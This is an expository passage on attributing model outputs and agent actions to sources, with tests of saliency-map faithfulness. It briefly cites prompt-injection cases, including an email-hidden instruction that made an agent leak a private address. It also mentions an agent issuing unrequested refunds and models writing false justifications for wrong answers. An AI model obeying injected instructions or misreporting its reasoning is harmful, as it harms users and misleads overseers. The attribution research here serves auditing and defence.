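Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives lightly and heavily masked copies equal weight. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. A linear fit to 32 ablations attributed the answer mainly to two sentences. The answer's probabilities fell into four clusters, depending on whether each of the two was present. Removing both had about the same effect as the sum of removing each alone, so a linear function described the model's behaviour well.

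Thirty-two measurements are enough to estimate the 98 weights here, though they would normally be too few, because only a few sentences matter. If k of d sentences affect the statement, the number of ablations needed grows only in proportion to k × log d. Attributing a statement to single words is harder, because it may depend on many of them and their effects are less independent.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and on questions about Wikipedia articles, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 ablations, it matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, average attention and text similarity. Average attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. When a malicious instruction hidden in the context had changed the model's reply, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time.

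Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that the runs take 32 times as much compute as generating the reply, although they can happen in parallel. Explaining another statement in the same reply takes almost no extra compute because it reuses the same runs.

### Reducing the number of model runs

Leave-one-out is slow for long contexts because it needs a run for every sentence. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, speed it up in four ways:

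- **Caching.** A transformer's activations for a token depend only on the tokens up to that point. After deleting sentence 50, we can reuse the stored activations for the first 49. This saves about half the computation and doesn't change the scores.
- **Working down from paragraphs.** Delete whole paragraphs first, then score single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. With ten paragraphs, one might keep two.
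- **A smaller model.** Use a small model from the same family to compute the probability of the large model's reply.
- **Pruning.** Use the small model to discard unlikely sentences, then score the rest with the large one.

On questions that require several documents, small models discarded half the sources but kept 90% of the important ones. Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster for models with about 70 billion parameters, so that it ran about 30 times faster than generating the reply. Its scores were also closer to the exact scores than those of earlier methods.

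AT2, the method of Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoids new ablations altogether. Averaging attention weights treats all heads alike, but some are much more informative than others. For a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head in layer 19 of Phi-3.5-mini concentrated on the three distances in the text, while two other heads concentrated on unrelated words. AT2 therefore gives each head its own coefficient:

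score of source s = Σ_h θ_h × (attention from the statement to s in head h).

AT2 learns the coefficients θ_h once per model, fitting them to the measured effects of random ablations on a set of training examples. Scoring a new reply then requires only its attention weights. AT2 did about as well as methods that run many ablations for each reply, which suggests that average attention is unreliable largely because of the averaging. AT2 requires access to the model's internals.

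These shortcuts come without a guarantee of accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove one for leave-one-out scores. They let w_i run from 0 (token i fully present) to 1 (token i fully masked) and expand the output score φ around the full prompt. When only token i is masked,

φ = φ(0) + ∂φ/∂w_i + A_ii + higher-order terms,

where A is the matrix of second-order coefficients. One backward pass gives the slopes for all tokens. For 10,000 tokens, A has 100 million entries, but we need only those on its diagonal. Take a random vector g whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of g_i × (Ag)_i over many such vectors is A_ii, because the other entries cancel out. Computing Ag doesn't require building A, and each random vector helps estimate the scores of all tokens at once. Higher-order terms work similarly.

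The guarantee assumes stability, meaning that the coefficients shrink quickly at higher orders. The number of model evaluations for an error of about ε is then proportional to

√log(1/ε) / ε,

however long the prompt is. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm using the same kind of evaluation can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

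The evidence that real models are stable is still limited. The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and one prompt with 12 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Liaw and colleagues computed that passage's score exactly and applied the method to the other eleven. The coefficients shrank over the first four orders, but deleting each of the 12 passages in turn might have been faster. The result matters more for very long prompts, but nobody has tested it on them yet.

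### Chains through text

All these methods leave the rest of the text unchanged when they delete a source, so they can miss sources that influenced the output through something the model wrote earlier. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the context gives a man's birth year as 1990, and the model writes that he was born in 1990 and is 34 years old. Deleting the source sentence may hardly affect the probability of "34 years old", because the model's own statement of the birth year remains.

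This case has the same structure as the two-input network in which x2 copies x1. Here, x1 is a sentence in the prompt and x2 is a reasoning step that restates it. If we delete x1 but keep the old x2, x1 gets a score of 0, even though x2 exists only because of x1.

Reasoning models write many such steps before they answer. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, score every step as well as the answer. Their method, AttriCoT, splits the question and the output into units, then models the average log-probability per token of output unit t as

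Σ_s α_st × [question unit s is present] + Σ_r β_rt × [earlier output unit r is present] + constant,

where each bracket is 1 or 0. It deletes one unit at a time and records the effect on all later units. A text with 60 units therefore needs about 60 forward passes, not one for each of the 1,770 pairs. With these single deletions and no sparsity penalty, the fitted coefficients are exactly leave-one-out scores. A variant that also deletes random pairs takes twice as many runs and did only slightly better.

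Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, using five sets of problems. For each output unit, they deleted up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the top-ranked, and measured the area under the curve of falling log-probability. They compared AttriCoT with Thought Anchors, an earlier method that also deletes sentences but measures the shift in the model's whole distribution over next tokens. On grade-school mathematics problems, AttriCoT's area was 3% to 19% larger than the area for the better version of Thought Anchors. Thought Anchors was slightly ahead for one model on logic puzzles.

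The scores also showed that the first reasoning steps depended heavily on the question and later ones less, but the dependence rose again around the middle or late stages. Wei and colleagues suggest that it rose because the models were checking a provisional answer against the question, though they haven't yet tested this.

AttriCoT scores each direct link separately. A link from the question to a step shows that the question made that step's wording likely, but the model might have reached the same answer through different steps. Measuring a sentence's full effect would require deleting it and having the model rewrite everything that follows many times, which takes far more compute.

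Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, follow the links backward through a conversation. Their procedure works with any method that scores earlier text:

1. Score all earlier turns for their influence on the chosen statement, and keep the top three.
2. If a turn comes from the user or the system prompt, stop there.
3. If it is a tool result, go to the model's turn that called the tool.
4. If the model wrote the turn, explain that turn in the same way, going back up to eight levels.
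5. Drop any link whose score is less than 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

In one conversation, an airline's agent told a customer that travel insurance would provide a full refund. A single pass gave the highest score to a tool result that confirmed the cancellation but didn't mention insurance. Tokengeist instead traced the statement to an earlier turn in which the agent had worked out that the customer was eligible, and from there to the customer's health reason and the insurance entry in the booking record. It then traced the lookup of that record to the user ID the customer had given near the start.

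Tang and colleagues call the single-pass failure "provenance collapse" and built a benchmark of 3,970 statements from 685 conversations to measure it. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on the larger part of the benchmark, which consists of conversations with airline and retail agents. Source recall is the share of original sources that the method found. Link accuracy is an F1 score, which also penalises wrong links.

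| Scoring method | Source recall, single pass | Source recall, Tokengeist | Link accuracy, single pass | Link accuracy, Tokengeist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 18.6% | 89.1% | 20.3% | 52.5% |
| AT2 | 21.0% | 88.0% | 17.0% | 40.3% |
| Text similarity (mean over four models) | 39.8% | 76.5% | 10.3% | 14.7% |

The high recall overstates how good the traces are. Text similarity, which uses nothing from inside the model, still reaches 76.5% recall, because a search that branches three ways and stops at user messages will find many of the right messages. Its link accuracy is only 14.7%, so most of the path is wrong. Average attention is much more accurate on links, so the choice of scoring method still matters.

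The reference answers also limit what the benchmark can establish. These answers, which language models produced and humans checked on a sample, record where the information in a statement came from. GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's turns in the airline and retail conversations, so Llama's attention shows how Llama processes the transcript, not why GPT-4.1 wrote what it did. Tang and colleagues also had models trace conversations that those models had generated, and tracing back step by step again worked better than a single pass.

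### Tracing an agent's action

An agent can do something undesirable without any error in the record. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer service agent that issues a refund when the customer has asked only about a late delivery. It does so because of a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings.

To find such causes, they reveal the history one step at a time. The score of step i is the increase in the action's log-probability when that step is added:

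g_i = log p(action | steps 1 to i) − log p(action | steps 1 to i−1).

Within the highest-scoring steps, the method ranks sentences by adding two quantities: how much the log-probability falls when the sentence is removed, and how close the log-probability given only that sentence comes to the log-probability given the full history. In one case, an agent instructed to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. In another, an agent leaked a private address, and the top-ranked sentence was an instruction hidden in an email the agent had opened.

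The sentence the method ranked highest matched human annotations 94% of the time, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. But the test used only eight trajectories, all built by Qian and colleagues, and the gap is equivalent to 15 matches out of 16 versus 13 out of 16.

A larger benchmark gives a less favourable picture. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, collected 1,351 trajectories and labelled the main cause of each final behaviour, which could be a user instruction, a memory, a tool result or another earlier step. Revealing steps in order ranked the correct cause first in only 36.9% of cases. For refusals of unsafe requests, the figure was 15.4%. Which method does better depends on the behaviour:

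| Behaviour | Revealing steps in order | Removing one step |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action, AgentDojo trajectories | 35.1% | 60.2% |
| Unsafe action, Agent3Sigma Stage trajectories | 31.2% | 59.7% |

The two-input network suggests one reason. Revealing its inputs in order gives all the credit to the first, while removing them one at a time gives no credit to either. Revealing an agent's steps in order likewise favours the earliest ones, which is often right for an ordinary task because the user's request starts the task. The agent then repeats the request, so removing the original leaves the repetitions in place and may give the original little credit. Favouring early steps is less helpful when a later injected instruction causes the action.

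Attribution is also difficult because one action can have several correct explanations. When an agent cancels a reservation, an auditor may want to know which policy allowed it or where the reservation number came from. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the auditor's question part of the input. Its benchmark, A³Bench, has 1,396 questions about policies, the origin of details, the spread of errors and unsafe behaviour.

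One method uses small open models to analyze an agent's trajectory. It compares the actual action with an alternative that lacks the detail in question, and computes how sensitive a small model's preference between the two is to each earlier token. It then gives more weight to tokens whose meaning is close to the question. If three small models rank the same step highest, the method returns that step. Otherwise, another language model chooses among their leading candidates.

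On 1,041 held-out questions, this system identified the correct source 64.5% of the time. ContextCite and leave-one-out, run on the same small models, did so 32% to 45% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the task, because neither method takes the question into account. The benchmark's labels are based on the visible record, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the step caused the agent's decision.

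### Asking the model what it relied on

The simplest alternative is to ask the model. Wei and colleagues prompted each reasoning model to rank the earlier steps by their importance to each later one. They gave the same task to GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that had not written the reasoning. The table shows the area under the deletion curve on the grade-school problems, using the better of two prompts for each model.

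| Ranking by | DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| The model itself | 107 | 118 | 61 | 67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 136 | 143 | 62 | 72 |

AttriCoT, which deletes units of text, did about twice as well as asking the models, and the models ranked their own steps no better than GPT-OSS-120B did. The test favours AttriCoT because it also works by deleting text. A model might also list the steps that logically justify a conclusion, which would be a reasonable answer to a different question. Neither point explains why the models had no advantage over GPT-OSS-120B on their own reasoning. They were probably interpreting the text as any reader would.

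The A³Bench results support the same conclusion. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues asked two models for the sources of the actions in the held-out set. GPT-4.1, which had taken those actions, was right 57.1% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had not, was right 60.4% of the time. Newer models may do better on both tests, especially where careful reading of the record is enough.

A model's account of what led to its answer can also be false in ways a reader can't detect from the text. Wei and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models given incorrect hints wrote elaborate justifications for the wrong answers. Asking the model is a quick way to get candidate sources, but someone still has to delete or change them to find out whether they affected the answer.

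### When deleting text misleads

Redundant sources are the most serious problem for deletion. Suppose two sentences each contain the answer, and the statement has a probability of 0.99 when at least one is present and 0.01 when both are missing. As in the two-input network, leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of about 0. ContextCite's linear fit to all four combinations, without the sparsity penalty, gives each a weight of 4.6 on the logit scale. This identifies both sources, but the fit wrongly predicts that deleting one would lower the probability to 0.91.

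More copies make this worse. With five, a random ablation deletes all of them once in 32 tries on average, so there is a 36% chance that none of 32 ablations does. With ten, that chance is about 97%, and every copy will then probably score close to zero. AttriBoT's shortcut of starting with paragraphs may similarly discard every paragraph that repeats the answer. One remedy is to group sentences with the same content and delete them together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also suggest setting aside a few ablations and checking whether the scores predict their effects.

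A low score can also mean that the model learned the fact in training. If a prompt contains an article about France, deleting it will hardly change the probability that the model names Paris as the capital. The article supports the answer but didn't cause it, so the low score is correct. A user who wants to check the answer still needs a corroborative citation to the article.

Deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a context places John in Boston and Charlie in New York, then adds, "He sometimes visits San Francisco." "He" refers to Charlie, but if we delete the sentence about Charlie, it refers to John. The change in the model's output then reflects both the missing sentence and the new, false claim that John visits San Francisco. Similarly, deleting a user's request from an agent's history can leave a tool call that nobody asked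 for. Deleting whole paragraphs or exchanges avoids many of these broken references but identifies the source less precisely.

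## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Different methods often give conflicting scores for the same output. For the two-input network f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), we could work out by hand what each method's answer meant, but nobody has the correct scores for a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead test whether the scores behave as faithful ones should.

It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least computation. Randomising the network's weights requires only a few extra saliency maps per input. Deleting features requires dozens of runs of the network per input, and other tests require training new networks.

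### Randomising the network

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on the network it is supposed to explain. For example, an edge detector traces the outlines in a photograph without using a neural network, yet its output looks much like some saliency maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They compute a map, replace the network's weights with random numbers, and compute the map again. In the main version, they randomise one layer after another, from output to input. If the map hardly changes, it can't help anyone find a fault in what the network learned.

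Another test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, this network does no better than guessing. If a saliency method produces matching maps for this network and one trained on the correct labels, the method doesn't explain how a network relates images to labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same whichever layers were random. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. On a photograph of a bird, their maps still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of layers were randomised. The rankings of pixels by the absolute size of their scores also stayed similar. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as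 they randomised the top layers.

The outline survives because both methods multiply slopes by pixel values, so the image shapes the map whatever the slopes are. Showing only the size of each score therefore hides its sign, which is the part that depends most on the network. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth system, also compares each map with the input, which helps to show how much of the map copies the input.

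### Criticisms of the randomisation test

Pure noise passes the test easily, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A common way to compare two maps is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which depends on the covariance between matching patches. If a method outputs fresh random numbers each time, the covariance is zero and the relevant factor shrinks to

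C / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches and C is a constant. A method with noisy maps, such as the plain gradient, can therefore get a good result partly because of the noise.

Another problem is that a partly randomised network still has much in common with the original. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, whatever weights the upper layers have, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, whose connections can skip layers, the class scores still correlated with the original ones after a layer was randomised.

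Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did badly on the randomisation test but beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on an occlusion test. This may be because edges matter to most image networks, so a map of edges can mark influential pixels without showing anything specific to one network.

The choice of images also affects the result. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so an untrained network may respond to the same pixels as a trained one. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. On this task, the guided backpropagation maps for the trained and untrained networks clearly differed.

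The two-input network shows how a correct method can fail on a single input. Suppose the randomised version is

1 − ReLU(1 − 3x1 − 0.2x2).

At (1, 1), the gradient is (0, 0) for both networks, so the gradient map doesn't change, even though it gives the correct slopes for each network. The integrated gradients scores do change, from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.94, 0.06). The test should therefore average over many inputs.

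Recent studies show that the test result also depends heavily on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map appears to fail clearly under cosine similarity, which was 0.963 between the maps from before and after full randomisation. However, the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last layers of a network and found a rank correlation of about 1.00 for SplitLRP, but an SSIM of only about 0.5. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues.

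*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, 2023) describes two revisions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT reduces the effect of noise by sampling. Efficient MPRT avoids similarity measures and checks whether the saliency map becomes more complex after full randomisation. A method that outputs noise shouldn't pass this test, because its maps are equally complex before and after. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops both tests.

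Passing therefore means only that the map depends on the weights. If a map fails on one measure, other measures and images are worth trying. If it still doesn't change when the network's outputs do, it is unsuitable for debugging.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test checks whether high-scoring features affect the output. We remove features one step at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and plot the output after each step. A faithful ranking should make the output fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts with an empty input and adds features in the same order, so a large area is good. Petsiuk and colleagues popularised both tests in their work on RISE.

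Suppose an image has four patches and the network's output is

0.1 + 0.5a + 0.2b + 0.1c,

where each letter is 1 if we can see that patch and 0 if not. Patch d has no effect.

| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Area |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Average of all orders | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.50 |
| d, c, b, a | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.70 |

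We get the area in the first row by averaging each pair of neighbouring outputs, which gives 0.65, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, and then taking the mean of these. Inserting the patches in the order a, b, c, d gives outputs of 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, with an area of 0.70.

The deletion test can't distinguish between the competing answers for the two-input network. Whichever input we remove first, the output stays at 1, then falls to 0 when we remove the other, so every set of scores has a deletion area of 0.75. The test also uses only the order of the scores, not their sizes.

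Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues that Sarpong and Commey describe, does use the sizes. Applied to removals, it is

E[(sum of the removed features' scores − actual fall in the output)²].

For the two-input network, suppose we are equally likely to remove x1 alone, x2 alone or both. The scores (0.5, 0.5) have an infidelity of 0.17, and (0, 0) has 0.33. The best scores are (1/3, 1/3), with 0.11. No scores reach zero, because the effect of removing both inputs isn't the sum of the effects of removing each one. If we only ever remove one input at a time, (0, 0) has an infidelity of zero. The best scores depend on which removals we consider relevant.

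### Removing equal amounts

A comparison is also unfair if it removes more of the input for one method than for another. Some tests for text keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so that the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. These tests keep more of the text for a method whose scores are generally high.

Huang and Chan measured this on film reviews with Llama. The expected number of words kept was 80 for random scores, 18 for integrated gradients and 8 for a method that zeroes tokens' value vectors. Random scores got 0.132 on sufficiency and integrated gradients got 0.089, so random scores appeared to be the better explanation because they kept more than four times as many words.

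To correct this, they raise every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ_i s_i^α = π,

where m is the number of words. For example, scores of 0.64 and 0.36 keep half the words on average. With α = 0.5, they become 0.8 and 0.6, which keep 70%. The order of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 5% to 95% and measure the area under the resulting curve. After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both of their main models.

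### Controls that ignore the network

In the four-patch example, an area of 0.30 is good because a random order would give 0.50. Real tests need a similar comparison with maps that don't depend on the network. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026), a study of networks that detect AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews, used three such controls: random scores, a blob in the centre of the image, and an edge map.

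They blurred regions in order of their scores and measured the average fall in the detector's raw output. The table shows how much larger this fall was than when the scores were random. The test used 200 photographs that an AI tool had edited in one area and 60 entirely AI-generated images.

| Map | Edited images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177 | +0.106 |
| Occlusion | +0.176 | +0.113 |
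| Attention rollout | +0.159 | +0.078 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.119 | +0.069 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 |
| Blob in the centre | +0.037 | −0.058 |
| Edge map | +0.015 | −0.037 |

Twelve of the fifteen real methods beat the random map on edited images and eight did on generated ones, counting only differences whose 95% interval lay above zero. The blob and the edge map did not beat it on either. If none of these seventeen maps were better than random, we would expect fewer than one to meet this criterion by chance. RISE and occlusion have some advantage, since they also work by hiding parts of the image.

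With an earlier detector, none of the maps beat the random one on edited images. That detector called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, so its output hardly responded to anything in them. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends on the detector as well as the methods. The earlier result doesn't show that the methods were unfaithful, because there was almost no change in output for them to explain.

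The controls did much better when measured by overlap with the edited area. The edge map's highest-scoring point fell inside that area in 65% of the images, compared with 60.5% for occlusion. People tend to edit distinct objects near the middle of a photograph, so a map can highlight the edit without using the detector. As with the LSC metric, a map can score well on overlap for reasons unrelated to the original prediction.

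Overlap scores also depend on the cut-off for counting a pixel as highlighted. In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Aksoy (2025) compared maps from seven methods with outlines of skin lesions. LIME ranked fourth at a cut-off of 0.3 and first at 0.7. Averaging over 19 cut-offs removes this arbitrary choice, but the result still measures a map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

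It is also worth checking that a method returned a usable map. Kuturin and colleagues had to leave out one standard method because, with their software, it scored every pixel of every image as zero.

### How the replacement value changes the result

The value that replaces a deleted feature can determine which methods appear to work. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show this for breast MRI scans in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. Their network classifies scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They deleted patches by making them black or white, filling them with the darkest value in the scan, or using attention masking, which stops the network from attending to them. The table gives deletion areas; lower is better.

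| Ranking | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM is barely better than random and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. With attention masking, both are clearly better than random. Grad-CAM's area hardly changes between the two methods, so most of the difference comes from a change in the random ranking's area. The black patches were ten standard deviations below the average brightness, outside the range of the test scans. Patches this extreme probably disrupt the network wherever they are, so deleting random patches lowers its confidence almost as fast as deleting important ones.

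Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely without adding artificial brightness values. That is a good reason, but attention masking works only for transformers. The larger gaps it produces between methods are not in themselves evidence that it is more accurate.

The choice of what replaces a deleted region can even reverse the direction of a result. When Kuturin and colleagues used the average colour instead of a blur on their earlier detector, the advantage of a whole family of methods that score connected regions changed sign.

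The MRI study also shows that a test should compare maps of the same output. A Grad-CAM map explains one class, while an attention map is the same for all classes. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 for attention from the last layer. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage over attention therefore came from targeting the right class.

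### Retraining and realistic replacements

ROAR (remove and retrain), a test by Hooker and colleagues, deals with off-distribution inputs by training new networks on them:

1. Compute a map for every image and mask the same share of top-ranked pixels in each.
2. Train a new network on the masked images and measure its accuracy on masked test images.
3. Repeat the process with randomly chosen pixels.

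The new network has seen masked pixels throughout its training, so they should no longer confuse it. If its accuracy falls much further than with random masking, the top-ranked pixels contained information that is hard to replace. Poolpol and colleagues report that several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings on this test. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that its own maps passed both ROAR and weight randomisation. A companion test, KAR (keep and retrain), keeps only the top-ranked pixels and checks whether a new network can learn the task from them.

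Retraining tests a different network, however, which may use information that the original ignored. Suppose x2 copies x1 in the data, and the original network reads only x1. A correct map highlights x1. If we remove x1 and retrain, the new network can learn the task from x2, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the correct map fails the test. A poor map can also leave information in the shape of the removed region. If that region always matches the exact outline of the dog, the new network can recognise dogs from the outline.

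ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Testing seven methods at five levels of masking requires training 35 networks, plus five more for the random control. Sarpong and Commey still consider it one of the more defensible tests, because it controls for unusual inputs.

ROAD (remove and debias) keeps the original network and replaces the removed pixels with more realistic values. For example, it can estimate them from the surrounding pixels, so no sharp black shape remains. This takes far less computation than ROAR and still tests the network we want to explain. But a realistic replacement can restore the information we meant to remove. If we remove part of a striped shirt, the replacement will probably have stripes too. The output may then stay the same even if the stripes mattered.

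### Planting a known cause

The most direct test is to create a network whose behaviour has a known cause and see whether the method finds it. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text in which Bastings and colleagues add shortcuts to the training data. For example, we could add the word "umbrella" to most of the positive film reviews. After training, we need to check that the network uses the shortcut, perhaps by adding "umbrella" to negative reviews and seeing whether it labels them differently. We should expect a faithful method to rank the word near the top only if the network uses it.

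Yona and Greenfeld tested saliency maps on pictures of digits to which they had added a rectangle, a circle or nothing. They trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy, so the correct map for the same picture differs between the two networks. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

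They also placed photographs of objects from two groups side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label each pair by the object from one of the groups. With the trained network, both methods highlighted only the espresso, which determined the label, but with an untrained network they highlighted both photographs. These are example maps, so they don't show how often the methods succeed, but they are a strong reason not to dismiss guided backpropagation on the basis of the original randomisation test alone.

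A test with a planted cause shows only that a method can find causes of that kind. A method that finds a single added word may still miss a combination of words. Some causes also have no location in the input. Kuturin and colleagues first trained a detector on real photographs in WebP format and generated images in JPEG. It scored 0.9999 out of 1 on held-out images, but only 0.7254 after they converted the generated images to WebP. The detector had mostly learned to recognise the file format, which no highlighted region could have shown.

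Edited photographs can also be unreliable as planted tests. Kuturin and colleagues used 368 of them, each with a record of the area the editing tool was supposed to change. For half of the images, at least 17.5% of the changed area lay outside the recorded area. The selected detector also flagged only 75 of the 200 photographs in the main comparison. If a detector doesn't react to an edit, a map that highlights the edit is wrong, even if it matches the record.

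### When methods disagree

Different methods often produce conflicting maps for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Faithfulness measures can also conflict, and Tomsett and colleagues found that the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another.

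If two methods disagree even though they use the same output score, features and baseline, the next step is to rule out numerical error by rerunning each with many more samples or integration points. If they still disagree, they measure different things, and we should choose the one that fits the user's question.

Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. The plain gradient, gradient times input, LRP and leave-one-out all give (0, 0) for the two-input network, so anyone relying on their agreement would wrongly conclude that neither input mattered.

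### Stability under small changes

The usual sensitivity score tests the common expectation that similar inputs have similar explanations. It finds the largest change in the saliency map among nearby inputs with the same label. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that a large change may be correct, because a network can respond very differently to two images that look alike to a person. They therefore also require the class score to stay within a chosen distance δ of its original value, and train a generator to produce such images.

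The researchers tested well-trained and badly trained networks on the same data. On small colour photographs, integrated gradients was the least stable method by the usual score for the well-trained network, but the fourth most stable for the badly trained one. Their own score put the methods in the same order for both networks, which suggests that it depends less on the quality of the network.

A map can be stable without being faithful, since a map that never changes is perfectly stable. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, which they measured as the correlation between the scores of removed features and the resulting change in output. Integrated gradients was less stable but had higher fidelity.

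An unstable map can also be correct. In the two-input network, the gradient is (1, 1) at (0.49, 0.49) and (0, 0) at (0.51, 0.51). The output changes only from 0.98 to 1, so even the stricter definition could treat these inputs as similar. Both gradients are correct because the network levels off between the two points. Instability is still a practical problem. A user who sees only one map could draw the wrong conclusion about nearby inputs, and someone could exploit the instability to mislead users.

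### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that uses attribution scores. The table pairs each item with their example, which applies integrated gradients to an image classifier.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The network and the output score | ResNet-50, logit of the predicted class |
| The features, and any processing of the scores before display | Single pixels |
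| The baseline | A heavily blurred copy of the image |
| How the method represents absent features | Values from that blurred copy |
| The path or sampling scheme | Straight line, 200 points |
| Which mathematical properties hold | Completeness, among others |
| Numerical error and random seeds | Error below 1%, compared with 2,000 points |
| The result of a randomisation test | Passed when randomising layer by layer |
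| One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Insertion area 0.74; maximum change 0.18 for input changes up to 0.02 |
| Known weaknesses that may apply | Saturation; off-distribution images along the path |

The list covers the explanation well but includes too little about the tests. An insertion area of 0.74 is hard to interpret without the area for a random ranking, and in the MRI study the random ranking's deletion area ranged from 0.355 to 0.512 depending only on the replacement. A report should also give the replacement value used in the test, the results for a random map and at least one other control, and the number of inputs tested. For a randomisation test, it should include the similarity measure and whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. If a second reasonable replacement value changes the ranking of the methods, the report should include both results.

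## What attribution scores cannot establish

Suppose a method gives an applicant's income a high positive score for a loan approval. A slightly higher income may not raise the network's output further, even when the baseline is sensible and the numerical error is negligible. The score reflects how the output at the actual input differs from the output at the baseline, not how the output responds to small changes around the actual input.

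### One score, opposite behaviour

Three functions of a single input show the problem, with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. The first is f(x) = x. The second, g, rises with slope 2 to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls with slope −2 to 1 at x = 1. A small ReLU network can compute it as 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.75). The third, h, starts at 1, falls with slope −1 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then rises with slope 1. With only one input, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

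| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| h | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The scores for f and g are equal, but a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. The scores for f and h differ, even though the two functions are identical from 0.5 upward. h also changes with x, despite its score of 0. The plain gradient at x = 1 is 1 for f, −2 for g and 1 for h, so it has the correct sign in all three cases.

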